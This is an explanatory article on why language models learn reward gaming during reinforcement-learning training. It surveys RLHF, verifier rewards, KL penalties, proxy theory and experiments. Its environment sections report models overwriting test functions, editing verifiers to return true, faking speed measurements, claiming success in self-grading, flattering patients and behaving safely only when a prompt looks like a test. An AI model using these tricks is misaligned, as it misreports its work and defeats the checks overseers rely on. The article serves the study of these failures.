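# Causes of reward gaming and over-optimisation in reinforcement-learning training of language models

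## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and what reward gaming is

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, something scores the result, and training adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use it after first training the model to predict text. Reward gaming occurs when the program scores highly in a way its developers did not intend. Most researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists several more terms for it or for closely related concepts.

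OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the goal of the game to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points only by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that the score would still reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It scored 20 per cent more than human players on average, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track.

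The learning itself had worked. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, which is given for steps along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn, and notes that such rewards can change which behaviour is best. They are safe if they are "potential-based", which means, roughly, that they add reward for each gain on some measure of progress and deduct as much for each loss. A boat going in circles would then gain no reward overall. The targets in CoastRunners gave points on every lap, so circling was the better policy by the only measure that training used.

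A language model can end up in the same position. Suppose a developer wants a function that returns whether a given year is a leap year, and tests each attempt by checking that it returns true for 2000 and 2024 and false for 2023. The model can write the calendar rule, or it can write one line that returns true for 2000 and 2024 and false for everything else. Both programs pass all three tests, but the second is useless because it gets every other leap year wrong.

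### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it is a rule that gives every possible response a probability, and training changes that rule. The environment is the task and any files, tools or simulated surroundings that come with it. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final output. The grader is whatever assigns the reward. In the leap-year task, it is the program that runs the three tests.

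Each round of training starts from a prompt. The policy produces several rollouts for it, which differ because the policy picks each word with some randomness. The grader then gives each rollout a number. Say there are eight rollouts, with these results:

| What the rollout contains | Rollouts | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct calendar rule | 3 | 1 | +0.5 |
| The three test answers, hard-coded | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
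| Code that fails a test | 4 | 0 | −0.5 |

The comparison with the group's average comes from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The training code subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and, in the usual version, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the rollout's advantage, here +1 for the four that passed and −1 for the four that failed. The code then updates the model's internal weights so that the tokens (words or fragments of words) in the above-average rollouts become more likely and those in the below-average rollouts less likely. The process repeats with further prompts, over a great many rollouts.

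The reward is the update's only measure of an answer's quality, so the hard-coded answer gets the same advantage as the three correct ones. The size of that advantage depends on the rest of the group. On a task so hard that the hard-coded rollout was the only one of eight to pass, its advantage would be about +2.6. If all eight passed, or all eight failed, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the rewards. Training cannot directly reinforce a trick until the policy produces it in a rollout.

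### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that people will prefer one to the other. It predicts that people will choose each response half the time if the scores are equal, and the higher-scoring one about 73 per cent of the time if it leads by one point. The reward model then scores the rollouts, because asking people to judge every one would cost far too much.

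Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model, which imitates human taste, with an automatic check called a verifier. A response that passes the check earns a fixed reward, and any other response earns zero. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name and used the method for mathematics, where the verifier compares the final answer with a known one, and for instructions that a program can check. RLVR improved results on benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while performance on other tasks held up. Unit tests for code, like the three leap-year checks, are also verifiers.

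Nathan Lambert, who worked on that recipe and wrote the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes RLHF and RLVR as "Same RL loop, different reward source" in *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on the subject. GRPO fits this description, since *DeepSeekMath* paired it with a reward model and developers now also use it with verifiers. When an RLHF run and an RLVR run go wrong in different ways, the grader is therefore a natural first place to look for the cause, though the tasks and starting models usually differ as well.

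Each source of reward leaves something out. According to Wang and colleagues, RLHF uses a single number to represent human values that are varied and depend on context, and the policy can exploit surface features that tended to win approval, such as an authoritative tone. Some developers replace the human judges with another language model, and the reward then has that model's blind spots. A verifier's signal is more reliable but covers much less. It rewards the final answer regardless of the steps, so a correct guess with invented reasoning can receive as much reward as a proof.

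### Keeping the policy near its starting point

RLHF usually includes a brake. The policy does not maximise the reward alone but the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model that training started with:

reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The training code estimates it by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the difference between each response's log probability under the policy and under the starting model. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. If the starting model chose between two answers with equal probability and the trained policy chooses the first nine times in ten, the divergence is about 0.37.

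What the brake does follows from a short piece of mathematics that Lambert works through. The policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each response y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where r(y) is the reward. It is the starting model, tilted towards whatever scores well. A large β barely tilts it, and a small β concentrates nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring responses that the starting model could already produce.

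In the leap-year example, the starting model writes the correct rule 37.5 per cent of the time, the hard-coded trick 12.5 per cent and failing code 50 per cent, as in the table. With β set to 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of a passing response against a failing one by about 7.4. The best policy under the penalty then writes the correct rule 66 per cent of the time, the trick 22 per cent and failing code 12 per cent. The odds of the correct rule against the trick are still three to one, because both earn the same reward. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model but doesn't distinguish intended high scores from unintended ones, so it helps only to the extent that the starting model rarely produced the trick.

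Early RLHF on language models continually adjusted the penalty coefficient β to hit a target divergence. Later recipes mostly fixed β at a small value, and many RLVR recipes dropped the penalty. According to Lambert, the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2 to K3 were trained without it. Lambert and colleagues measured the trade-off in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set β to zero. Lambert links the move away from the penalty to a judgement that verifiable rewards are "much less prone to overoptimization than reward models". In *Lecture 9* of the same course, however, Lambert also reports reward hacking in large-scale training on verifiable and agentic tasks, where models exploit graders, test harnesses and tools instead of solving the task. The two remarks are compatible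 because a policy has little to exploit, however far it moves, unless the verifier has a loophole within reach, in which case a small move can be enough.

### Proxy rewards and when they can mislead

Training maximises a proxy reward, a number that stands in for a goal nobody has managed to write down in full. The points in CoastRunners, a reward model's score and the result of a test suite are all proxies. According to Wang and colleagues, a proxy goes wrong wherever it ranks responses differently from the true objective. These failures are harmless until something optimises against them. This is why people often cite Goodhart's law, the popular form of which is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

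Reward gaming and over-optimisation both result from the gap between the proxy reward and the intended goal, and writers often use the terms interchangeably. Gaming refers to how a response earned its score, while over-optimisation refers to the point in a training run when the proxy reward keeps rising but performance on the intended goal stops improving and starts to decline. Researchers have measured this pattern most carefully with reward models. The leap-year policy shows that gaming can increase without over-optimisation. After training, the trick appears nearly twice as often as before, but the share of correct programs also rises from 37.5 to 66 per cent, so training still improved performance on the developer's goal.

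Over-optimisation also differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure. Lambert points out that an over-optimised model does well on new examples too, when they are scored by the proxy. Setting aside more examples and scoring them with the same grader would therefore not reveal the problem.

Can a developer choose a proxy that is safe to maximise? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the question an exact form. Write J(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns. A proxy is hackable with respect to the true reward if there are two policies, A and B, such that

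J-proxy(A) > J-proxy(B) and J-true(A) < J-true(B)

That is, the proxy and the true reward rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy gives 1 for a clean attic and 0 for the other rooms. Policy A cleans only the attic, and policy B cleans the bedroom and the kitchen. The proxy is hackable because A scores higher on it, 1 to 0, while B scores higher on the true reward, 2 to 1.

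An incomplete proxy can pass this test. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, and the robot either cleans a room or does not, the proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders. A policy that leads on the proxy leads by at least one room, and the other policy can make up at most one room by cleaning the kitchen, which only ties the true rewards. This no longer holds if the robot can act at random. A policy that always cleans only the attic scores higher on the proxy than one that cleans the attic nine times in ten and the kitchen every time (1 to 0.9), but lower on the true reward (1 to 1.9). Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies that may act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks no policy above another.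 Language models act at random, so in practice no useful proxy for them is likely to pass.

The theorem shows that a bad pair of policies exists, but it doesn't show that training will move from the better policy to the worse one. The paper calls its definition conservative for this reason. It also cites experiments in which Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

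A later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, as stated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), comes closer to what developers worry about. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it gets a lower true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the reference is the untrained leap-year model, which has a true score of 0.375. A policy that always hard-codes the tests gets a perfect proxy score but a true score of zero, so it is a clear case of hacking. A policy that writes the correct rule three times in four and hard-codes the tests otherwise also gets a perfect proxy score, but its true score is well above the reference's. Because the grader gives both policies the same score, which one a training run reaches must depend on something other than the reward,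 such as what the starting model tends to try.

### Lambert's scheme of April 2025

Even if nearly every proxy is hackable in principle, we still need to explain why particular runs go wrong. Lambert proposed a short answer in April 2025 in *OpenAI's o3*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter about a reasoning model that OpenAI had just released. Lambert describes over-optimisation as what happens when the optimiser is stronger than the environment or reward function it learns from, and sorts the cases by period.

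In the first period, researchers trained agents to do things like control simulated robots and play games. Lambert attributes over-optimisation in this period to brittle environments and unrealistic tasks. His example is the half-cheetah, a two-legged figure in a physics simulator that was supposed to learn to run. Lambert and colleagues tuned the training so hard that it cartwheeled instead, which maximised its forward speed. In the second period, that of RLHF, over-optimisation came from poor reward functions, and models pushed too far could end up repeating random tokens. In the third period, that of RLVR, Lambert writes that over-optimisation "makes our models super effective and even weirder". His example is o3, which was strong at multi-step work with tools and sometimes reported actions it had not taken.

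Lambert's post divides over-optimisation by era and argues from examples, without experiments. He gives a cause for over-optimisation in control and in RLHF, but only a result for RLVR. The most likely causes there, which he does not give, are verifiers that pass wrong answers and verifiers that check only the answer. Applying the word over-optimisation to RLVR also stretches its meaning, since Lambert writes that the new kind does not make models worse at outcomes, only worse at language and at explaining themselves. That counts as harm to the goal if developers wanted readable reasoning as well as correct answers, and Lambert thinks they should.

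The eras also overlap. A coding agent trained in 2026 works among files and tools that can be as brittle as any simulator, and a verifier and a reward model may both score it in the same run. The boat example fits its era only loosely, since OpenAI blamed the reward function. Wang and colleagues argue that the instability comes mainly from reducing a rich objective to any simple score, and that the source of the reward only affects how the instability shows up.

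Lambert's scheme is still worth testing as a claim about causes, because it makes predictions that the theory of a single underlying fault does not. If a model learns a trick because the environment is brittle, repairing the environment should end the trick even if the grader stays the same. If quality falls because the reward model is imperfect, a better reward model should let training run further before the decline, even with the same tasks. And if strange language comes from a verifier that checks only the answer, it should appear even in runs where the verifier never accepts a wrong answer.

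## Training environments that are faulty or unlike the real task

Training environments can go wrong in at least four ways. A simulator may permit moves that are impossible in the real world. A task may be impossible to complete as instructed. The policy may have access to the scorer or to the answer it checks against. Finally, damage may have no consequences in the environment, or the policy may be able to recognise the environment as a test. Researchers have tested the third fault far more thoroughly than the others.

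### Simulators that permit impossible moves

Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, produced the cartwheeling half-cheetah while trying to improve an existing algorithm, which learns to predict how a simulated body will respond to each action and plans its moves from those predictions. Researchers usually choose the many settings of such algorithms by hand, including how far ahead to plan. Zhang and colleagues used automatic search methods instead, and the best agents earned about ten times as much reward as the hand-tuned ones.

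*The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that were learning to run and could stumble into a cartwheel. A chain of cartwheels built up much more speed than running, and some agents went so fast that the numbers in the simulator overflowed and it broke down. Zhang and colleagues also tuned the planning settings with a search method that kept replacing agents that stumbled with agents that ran better. Those agents learned to run fast but never learned to cartwheel.

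The reward function and the simulator both contributed. The reward counted forward speed however the agent achieved it, so cartwheels that were faster than running would have earned more reward even in a perfect simulator. Zhang and colleagues point out that the unlimited speed came from a bug. Their experiments varied the tuning but not the simulator, so we don't know whether fixing the bug would have stopped the cartwheels. Lambert's diagnosis of brittle environments fits the overflow better than the cartwheels.

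Language models train in simulators too, such as imitation websites and office software. Auriel W's *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* describes bugs that a practitioner who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models keeps finding in these simulators. In one example, a mock sales database returns records that are several minutes old. The agent acts sensibly on the old record, loses reward for it, and learns to avoid the correct procedure. In another, a request that takes too long silently returns a default value instead of an error, so the agent learns that the action always succeeds and never learns to retry. These examples come from experience, without measurements. They also differ from the half-cheetah example. The agent in the sales example learned a bad habit from a false signal rather than finding a trick that scores highly, so this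 is a training failure but not reward gaming.

### Tasks that nobody can do as stated

Suppose a typo makes one leap-year test expect true for 2023. The correct calendar rule fails, and a program can pass only by treating 2023 as a special case. If only one rollout in a group does this, it gets a large positive advantage and the others get a negative one, including any with the correct rule. Training then pushes the policy towards the special case and away from the correct rule.

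Developers try to filter out impossible tasks by measuring how often a model passes them. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered views from 18 people at AI companies and at the start-ups that build training environments. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, because a model learns nothing from a task that no rollout passes, and the task may be infeasible. But this filter doesn't check how the policy achieved its passes. An impossible task with one special-cased pass in 64 attempts would be kept, and in a group of 64 that pass would have an advantage of about +7.9. A better check, which one founder mentioned, is to have a second person solve the task without seeing the answer.

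### A scorer within reach

*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows how a policy can earn reward by editing a test. In its number puzzle, the policy must combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt includes two files, both of which the policy can edit. The policy should write its arithmetic in solution.py, and the function verify_solution in test.py checks it.

Say the numbers are 4, 6 and 25 and the target is 106. An honest rollout writes 25 × 4 + 6 in solution.py and leaves test.py alone. The verify_solution function confirms that the expression uses the right numbers and equals 106, and the rollout receives its reward. A gaming rollout writes anything in solution.py, such as 4, and replaces the body of verify_solution with a line that returns true. The training code then runs the edited test, which passes, and the rollout receives the same reward.

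An honest attempt succeeds only when the policy finds the right combination, but editing `test.py` works on every puzzle. If honest attempts pass one time in five, an edit earns five times as much reward on average. Each update therefore shifts probability towards editing, and the difference in average reward is largest on the hardest puzzles. Running a clean copy of `test.py` after the rollout would remove the advantage, because the expression `4` would then fail.

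*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports an extreme case in which two small language models were trained on programming problems with write access to the tests. After training, Phi-4-mini gamed the tests 99.9 per cent of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 78.9 per cent. They correctly solved only 1.2 and 1.9 per cent, respectively, of a separate set of problems. Gaming almost completely replaced correct programs, unlike in the leap-year example, where correct programs became more common alongside the trick.

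Models can sometimes find the answer to a task instead of working it out. Many coding tasks ask a model to fix a bug in a real project as it stood on some past date, and the project's version history may still contain the later fix. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that users of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark caught agents looking there for the fix. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described the same problem in training environments. NIST also reports that the evaluator Scale AI caught models searching the web for benchmark answers. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 per cent.

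### Harmless damage and recognisable tests

In a simulated workplace, bad work usually harms nobody. Auriel W gives the example of a customer-support agent that earns reward when a ticket changes from "open" to "resolved". The quickest way to earn it is to click "resolve", whether or not the customer's problem has gone away. A real customer would complain, but the simulated one has no effect on the score. Similarly, a coding agent graded only on test results loses no reward for deleting files or switching off a safety check, and gains none for the extra steps that careful work takes.

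Researchers could measure how much unpenalised damage contributes to recklessness by training the same model in two versions of an environment, only one of which deducts reward for damage outside the task. If the lack of a penalty causes recklessness, the model trained with the penalty should also be more careful in new settings.

A separate problem is that a training environment can look like a test. Auriel, in *Your Data Screams "This Is a Simulation" and the Model Acts Accordingly*, argues that models notice details such as nonsensical email addresses, and then look up the answer, game the scoring rubric or put in little effort. This is again a practitioner's opinion without data. Recognising a test also earns no reward in itself, and is useful to the policy only if test-like settings reward different behaviour from other settings, as they were set up to do in a recent experiment.

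### Four games with built-in loopholes

For *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, a team led by Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research built four "vulnerability games", each with a known loophole, and trained language models in them without telling the models to cheat. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* explains how the games work.

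| Game | Loophole | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Context-conditional compliance | Writing style reveals whether a prompt resembles a safety test | To answer safely in test-like settings and unsafely elsewhere |
| Audited self-grading | The policy reports whether its own answer is right, and audits are rare | To claim success regardless of the truth |
| Proxy metric gaming | The reward for a summary measures overlapping words and phrases | To write summaries that score well but are less useful |
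| Reward tampering | The policy submits its code in a data structure with an editable score field | To change the score instead of solving the task |

In the compliance and self-grading games, the policies found the trick by chance, and training then amplified it. In the summary game, the trick earned reward from the start. According to the conference abstract, the models often learned to exploit the loopholes, and their ordinary performance scores sometimes stayed steady or improved. A developer who watched only those scores could miss the problem.

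IBM Research presents the games as evidence that a flawed environment can mislead a model even when the reward function is correct. That description fits reward tampering, where the policy interferes with a channel it should not have been able to access. It fits the summary game less well, because counting shared words is a poor measure of a summary in any environment. It also fits the self-grading game less well, because the grader rewards claims that it rarely checks. The four games are good evidence that models learn to exploit several kinds of loophole during training, but they do not isolate the environment as the cause.

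### Opening and closing a loophole in Qwen3-4B

*Steering RL Training* describes a cleaner test, an environment in which Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solves medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. It doesn't mention that the policy can replace this function, without editing any files, by defining its own function with the same name. Researchers could easily make this mistake by loading the tests and then running the policy's code in the same program.

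Before training, the model gamed or tried to game the tests in only 0.09 per cent of attempts. With the loophole open, every run discovered it within about 80 to 100 training steps. The team then compared several ways of dealing with it, with these results:

| Training condition | Gaming rate after training |
|---|---|
| Loophole open | 79% |
| Loophole closed | about 0% |
| Loophole open, with a penalty for each gaming rollout | about 0% |
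| Loophole open, with gaming rollouts dropped from training | 0.9% |

Some replacement functions returned immediately without checking anything, some printed the results instead of checking them, and some contained wrong test cases that matched the policy's own wrong answers. In another 14 per cent of cases, the policy solved the problem correctly but still overwrote the function. The evaluation used other function names, such as verify_answer, so the policy had learned more than to write a function called "run_tests".

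To test whether the policy had misunderstood what the function was for, the team tried a prompt explaining that run_tests() raises an error if any test fails. Gaming fell to about 21 per cent, but the team ran this version only once. Misunderstanding may therefore explain some of the original rate, though probably not all of it.

This experiment supports the prediction, drawn from Lambert's scheme, that repairing a brittle environment should end the trick. Closing the loophole ended the gaming even though the model, the problems and the correct tests stayed the same, so the loophole caused the gaming in this environment. With the loophole still open, gaming also disappeared when a penalty removed its reward, so a faulty environment teaches a trick only if the trick is rewarded. The small remainder in the last row of the table fits this account. Dropping the gaming rollouts left in place those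 that overwrote the function but also solved the problem. Those still earned full reward, so overwriting continued to spread.

The penalties worked this well because the team could identify every gaming rollout by running the real tests. A developer who could run those tests during ordinary training would use them as the grader, so these runs are more useful as evidence about the causes of gaming than as a remedy.

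Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, repeated the coding experiment at larger scale, with ten runs per condition. The model gamed the tests in all ten runs on the standard problems, which it solved about 20 per cent of the time before training. Mixing in easier problems raised this starting rate to 49 per cent. The model then gamed the tests in only six of ten runs, and the gaming began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the easier runs made little difference. An environment that is too hard can thus encourage gaming, even if its loophole stays the same, because honest attempts earn less reward.

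Wong and colleagues also built a medical chat environment in which a patient's question ends by suggesting a diagnosis, which is right half the time. The policy earns 1 for matching a doctor's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient when the patient is wrong. It learned to agree with patients even though correct answers earn more, and the average rewards help to explain why. Always agreeing earns 1 half the time and 0.5 the other half, for an average of 0.75. A policy that ignores the suggestions would have to be right about three times in four to match that average, which is hard for a small model.

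The earlier abstract *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduced both the coding and the medical environment. It reports that the best interventions kept performance close to that of models trained without a loophole, with no significant rise in gaming. In the medical environment, Wong and colleagues used monitors, which flag suspicious rollouts so that training can penalise or discard them. Their improved designs reduced flattery by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of models trained without the partial reward.

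Their third environment asks for biographies of historical figures and rewards the number of facts, the share that are true and the overall quality. The policy learned to add invented facts, because the extra detail earned more reward than the inaccuracy lost. The best monitor, another language model acting as judge, reduced this by 86 points. A monitor that read the policy's internal activity reduced it by only 9 points, because it caught only about 30 per cent of the gaming that emerged in training.

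Wong and colleagues designed the medical reward to imitate a judge biased towards agreement, so the fault in that task lies in the grader. The medical and biography tasks have no files to alter or simulator to break, so only the coding task, of the three environments, tests what happens when a policy can interfere with its own scoring.

### Tampering by finished models

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found similar behaviour in models that companies had already trained when it gave them long software and AI research tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes several cases involving OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scorer had already computed the correct result for comparison, so o3 wrote code that searched the running program for that result and returned it. The code also disabled the synchronisation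 step that the scorer needed to measure running time, which made the program look almost infinitely fast. In another case, o3 replaced the evaluation function with one that always reported success.

The rate of reward gaming depended heavily on the task. METR found gaming in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks, and in roughly 30 per cent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 gamed the scorer in every run. METR suggests that seeing the whole scoring function made it easier to bypass and may also have given o3 the idea of doing so. But the RE-Bench tasks are also harder, and the software around the model differs, so it is unclear which difference caused the higher rate.

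Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several prompts and counted how often o3 began by planning to game the scorer. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), it did so in 16 runs with the original prompt and 19 when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer likely intended. That difference is too small to show that the request backfired. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with real consequences, o3 still gamed the scorer in 14 runs.

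*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes gaming easier to count by using a language model to alter the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradict the instructions. In some tasks it changes one expected result. In others it keeps the original test and adds a second that requires a different result for the same input. Models are told to follow the instructions when the tests conflict with them, and not to modify the tests. A model that does so should score zero, so every pass is a violation.

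GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of altered SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. SWE-bench tasks involve real software projects with many files. On short, self-contained problems with one changed result, GPT-5 passed only 2.9 per cent. Some models edited the tests. Others redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded, or counted how many times the test had called a function so that the function could return different outputs for the same input.

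Zhong and colleagues also tested how changing the conditions affected cheating. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but hurt performance on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them, but models could still cheat in other ways, such as special-casing the expected inputs. Letting models stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, with much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Access to the tests and the option to ask for help therefore affect how often a model cheats after training as well as during it.

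Passing an impossible test may not always be cheating, because a model that sees a contradiction between its instructions and the tests may be unsure which the developer meant. *Steering RL Training* avoids contradictory tests for this reason. The effect of prompt wording gives this objection some support. On the contradictory short problems, GPT-5's pass rate was 92 per cent with loose instructions and 1 per cent when the prompt told it to stop and report any flawed test. But confusion can't explain everything, since the 54 per cent rate on SWE-bench came with similarly strict instructions.

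Both studies show that models tended to game scorers in 2025, but neither shows which training environment caused this. METR's tests gave o3 no reward, so the behaviour must have come from elsewhere. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat in training environments that resembled these tests. In a task based on programming contests, o3 often tried to read an answer file that did not exist, which supports the inference because a model might do this if such files had existed in training. But METR had no access to the training environments, and a model could also pick up the idea from text about programming contests and cheating.

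### Do bought-in tasks teach cheating?

One explanation for the tendency is that AI companies wanted a great many training tasks quickly and bought them from outside suppliers, many of the tasks were defective, and models learned crude cheating from them. A writer on Redwood Research's blog reports hearing a related view, that companies had scaled up reinforcement learning on very poor environments because good ones were hard to find quickly. That view was about how fast capabilities would improve once better environments arrived, and the writer doubted that they would change the pace much. But its claim that companies trained on poor environments is also the first step in the explanation of cheating.

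Barber and Denain found some support for that step in their interviews. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and suppliers found it hard to maintain quality as they produced more. One researcher complained that "everyone" uses AI to throw together buggy imitation websites, and that many environments are useless as a result. But the interviews also gave evidence against the argument. Buyers and builders of environments named resistance to gaming as their most important quality requirement. They also have a financial reason to care, because one supplier, Mechanize, estimates that a company spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on, more than most tasks cost to buy. Barber and Denain also write that models had become better at not gaming over the previous year, when spending on environments was growing rapidly.

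A "low-quality" environment can be unrealistic, meaning it differs from the work the model will later do, or buggy, meaning it rewards the wrong behaviour. A real software project with its full version history is realistic, but it has a loophole if the history contains the fix. The LeetCode environment with its loophole closed is artificial, since nobody's job consists of solving such puzzles, yet it produced almost no gaming. Adding realism can even create loopholes, because real programmers can usually see and edit their tests, and internet access gives an agent more ways to find an answer. Auriel W points out that a model trained on perfectly clean data may fail when it meets typing errors and missing fields. That failure reflects a lack of skill rather than reward gaming. The argument about bought-in tasks therefore needs evidence that the tasks contain loopholes, not just that they look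 artificial.

Faulty training environments can explain a general tendency to game rewards only if a habit learned in one set of tasks carries over to others. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* provides direct evidence that it can. Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of coding environments with loopholes. Both models learned to game them, and the habit carried over to differently structured environments that they had not trained on. A large enough batch of defective tasks could therefore produce a general tendency. But Yudelson and Ivanov chose environments that a model could game, so their results don't show how defective the batches used in commercial training were.

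*Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) reports that Anthropic greatly reduced gaming in Claude 4 after Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become known for editing tests. Anthropic improved its environments, clarified its reward signals and added monitoring. Any of these changes could have produced the improvement, so it doesn't establish that faulty environments caused the gaming.

The companies hold the data needed to test whether buying tasks is the problem. They could take random samples of purchased and in-house tasks and have experts try to earn the reward without doing the work. If the in-house tasks had as many loopholes, buying would not be the problem. The companies could also check training logs for how often loopholes actually earned reward, which matters more than how many existed, since a policy cannot learn from a loophole it never finds. The most direct test would train two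 copies of the same model on the same purchased tasks, with the loopholes repaired for one copy, and compare them in new environments. The result would be easier to interpret if the comparison tracked a specific trick, such as reading future fixes from version histories. If purchased tasks taught that habit, the copy trained without those histories should search for them less often.

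## Learned reward models and over-optimisation

In RLHF, training can reward a bad answer because the reward model scores it too highly, even when the policy has no files to edit and no simulator bug to exploit. Every reward model makes some mistakes of this kind because it learns from a limited number of comparisons.

### Fitting scores to comparisons

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. Written out, the Bradley–Terry formula for the probability that people will prefer one response to another is:

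P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

Training adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. It minimises a loss, the average of −log P over the comparisons, where P is the probability the model gives to the choice people made. Suppose people preferred response A to response B. If the model scores them equally, P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 if A scores one point higher and rises to 1.31 if B does. Each update therefore pushes A's score up and B's score down, and pushes harder when the model scores B higher.

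The reward model is trained only on responses that people compared. For any other response, the score depends on how the model generalises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, even after extra text stops helping.

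These errors grow during RLHF because the policy changes while the comparisons usually stay fixed, so the reward model scores text that is less and less like its training data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured the effect by training reward models that differed only in their random seeds, 25 for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. The largest ones for summarising Reddit posts averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different responses, out of the same 16, more than half the time. As RLHF went on, the models' rankings of the policy's responses also became less similar, particularly when the KL penalty was weak. Accuracy on a test set is therefore weak evidence that a reward model scores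 the trained policy's responses accurately.

### Why the top-scoring response is usually overrated

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n selection. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights never change, so any harm must come from the selection.

Suppose that the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model adds an independent error of the same size. The best-scoring of 16 responses will have an average score of about 2.5 but an average quality of only 1.25. A response can come top because it is good or because the reward model overrated it, and usually both are partly true. Gao and colleagues give the general rule for normally distributed errors. The expected quality is the score multiplied by

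Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

with both averages set to zero. Here the fraction is one half. With 1,000 responses, the top score averages about 4.6 and the quality about 2.3. Selection from more responses still helps, though only half as much as the scores suggest.

Independent noise of this kind makes the reward model overestimate quality, but it cannot make quality fall as the score rises. That can happen only if the worst errors are concentrated among the highest scores. Suppose 90 per cent of responses are ordinary, with a quality and a score of 0, and 9.9 per cent are good, with both equal to 1. The other 0.1 per cent are impressive-sounding nonsense, with a quality of −1 and a score of 2.

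| Responses per prompt | Average score of the chosen response | Average quality of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | −0.26 |

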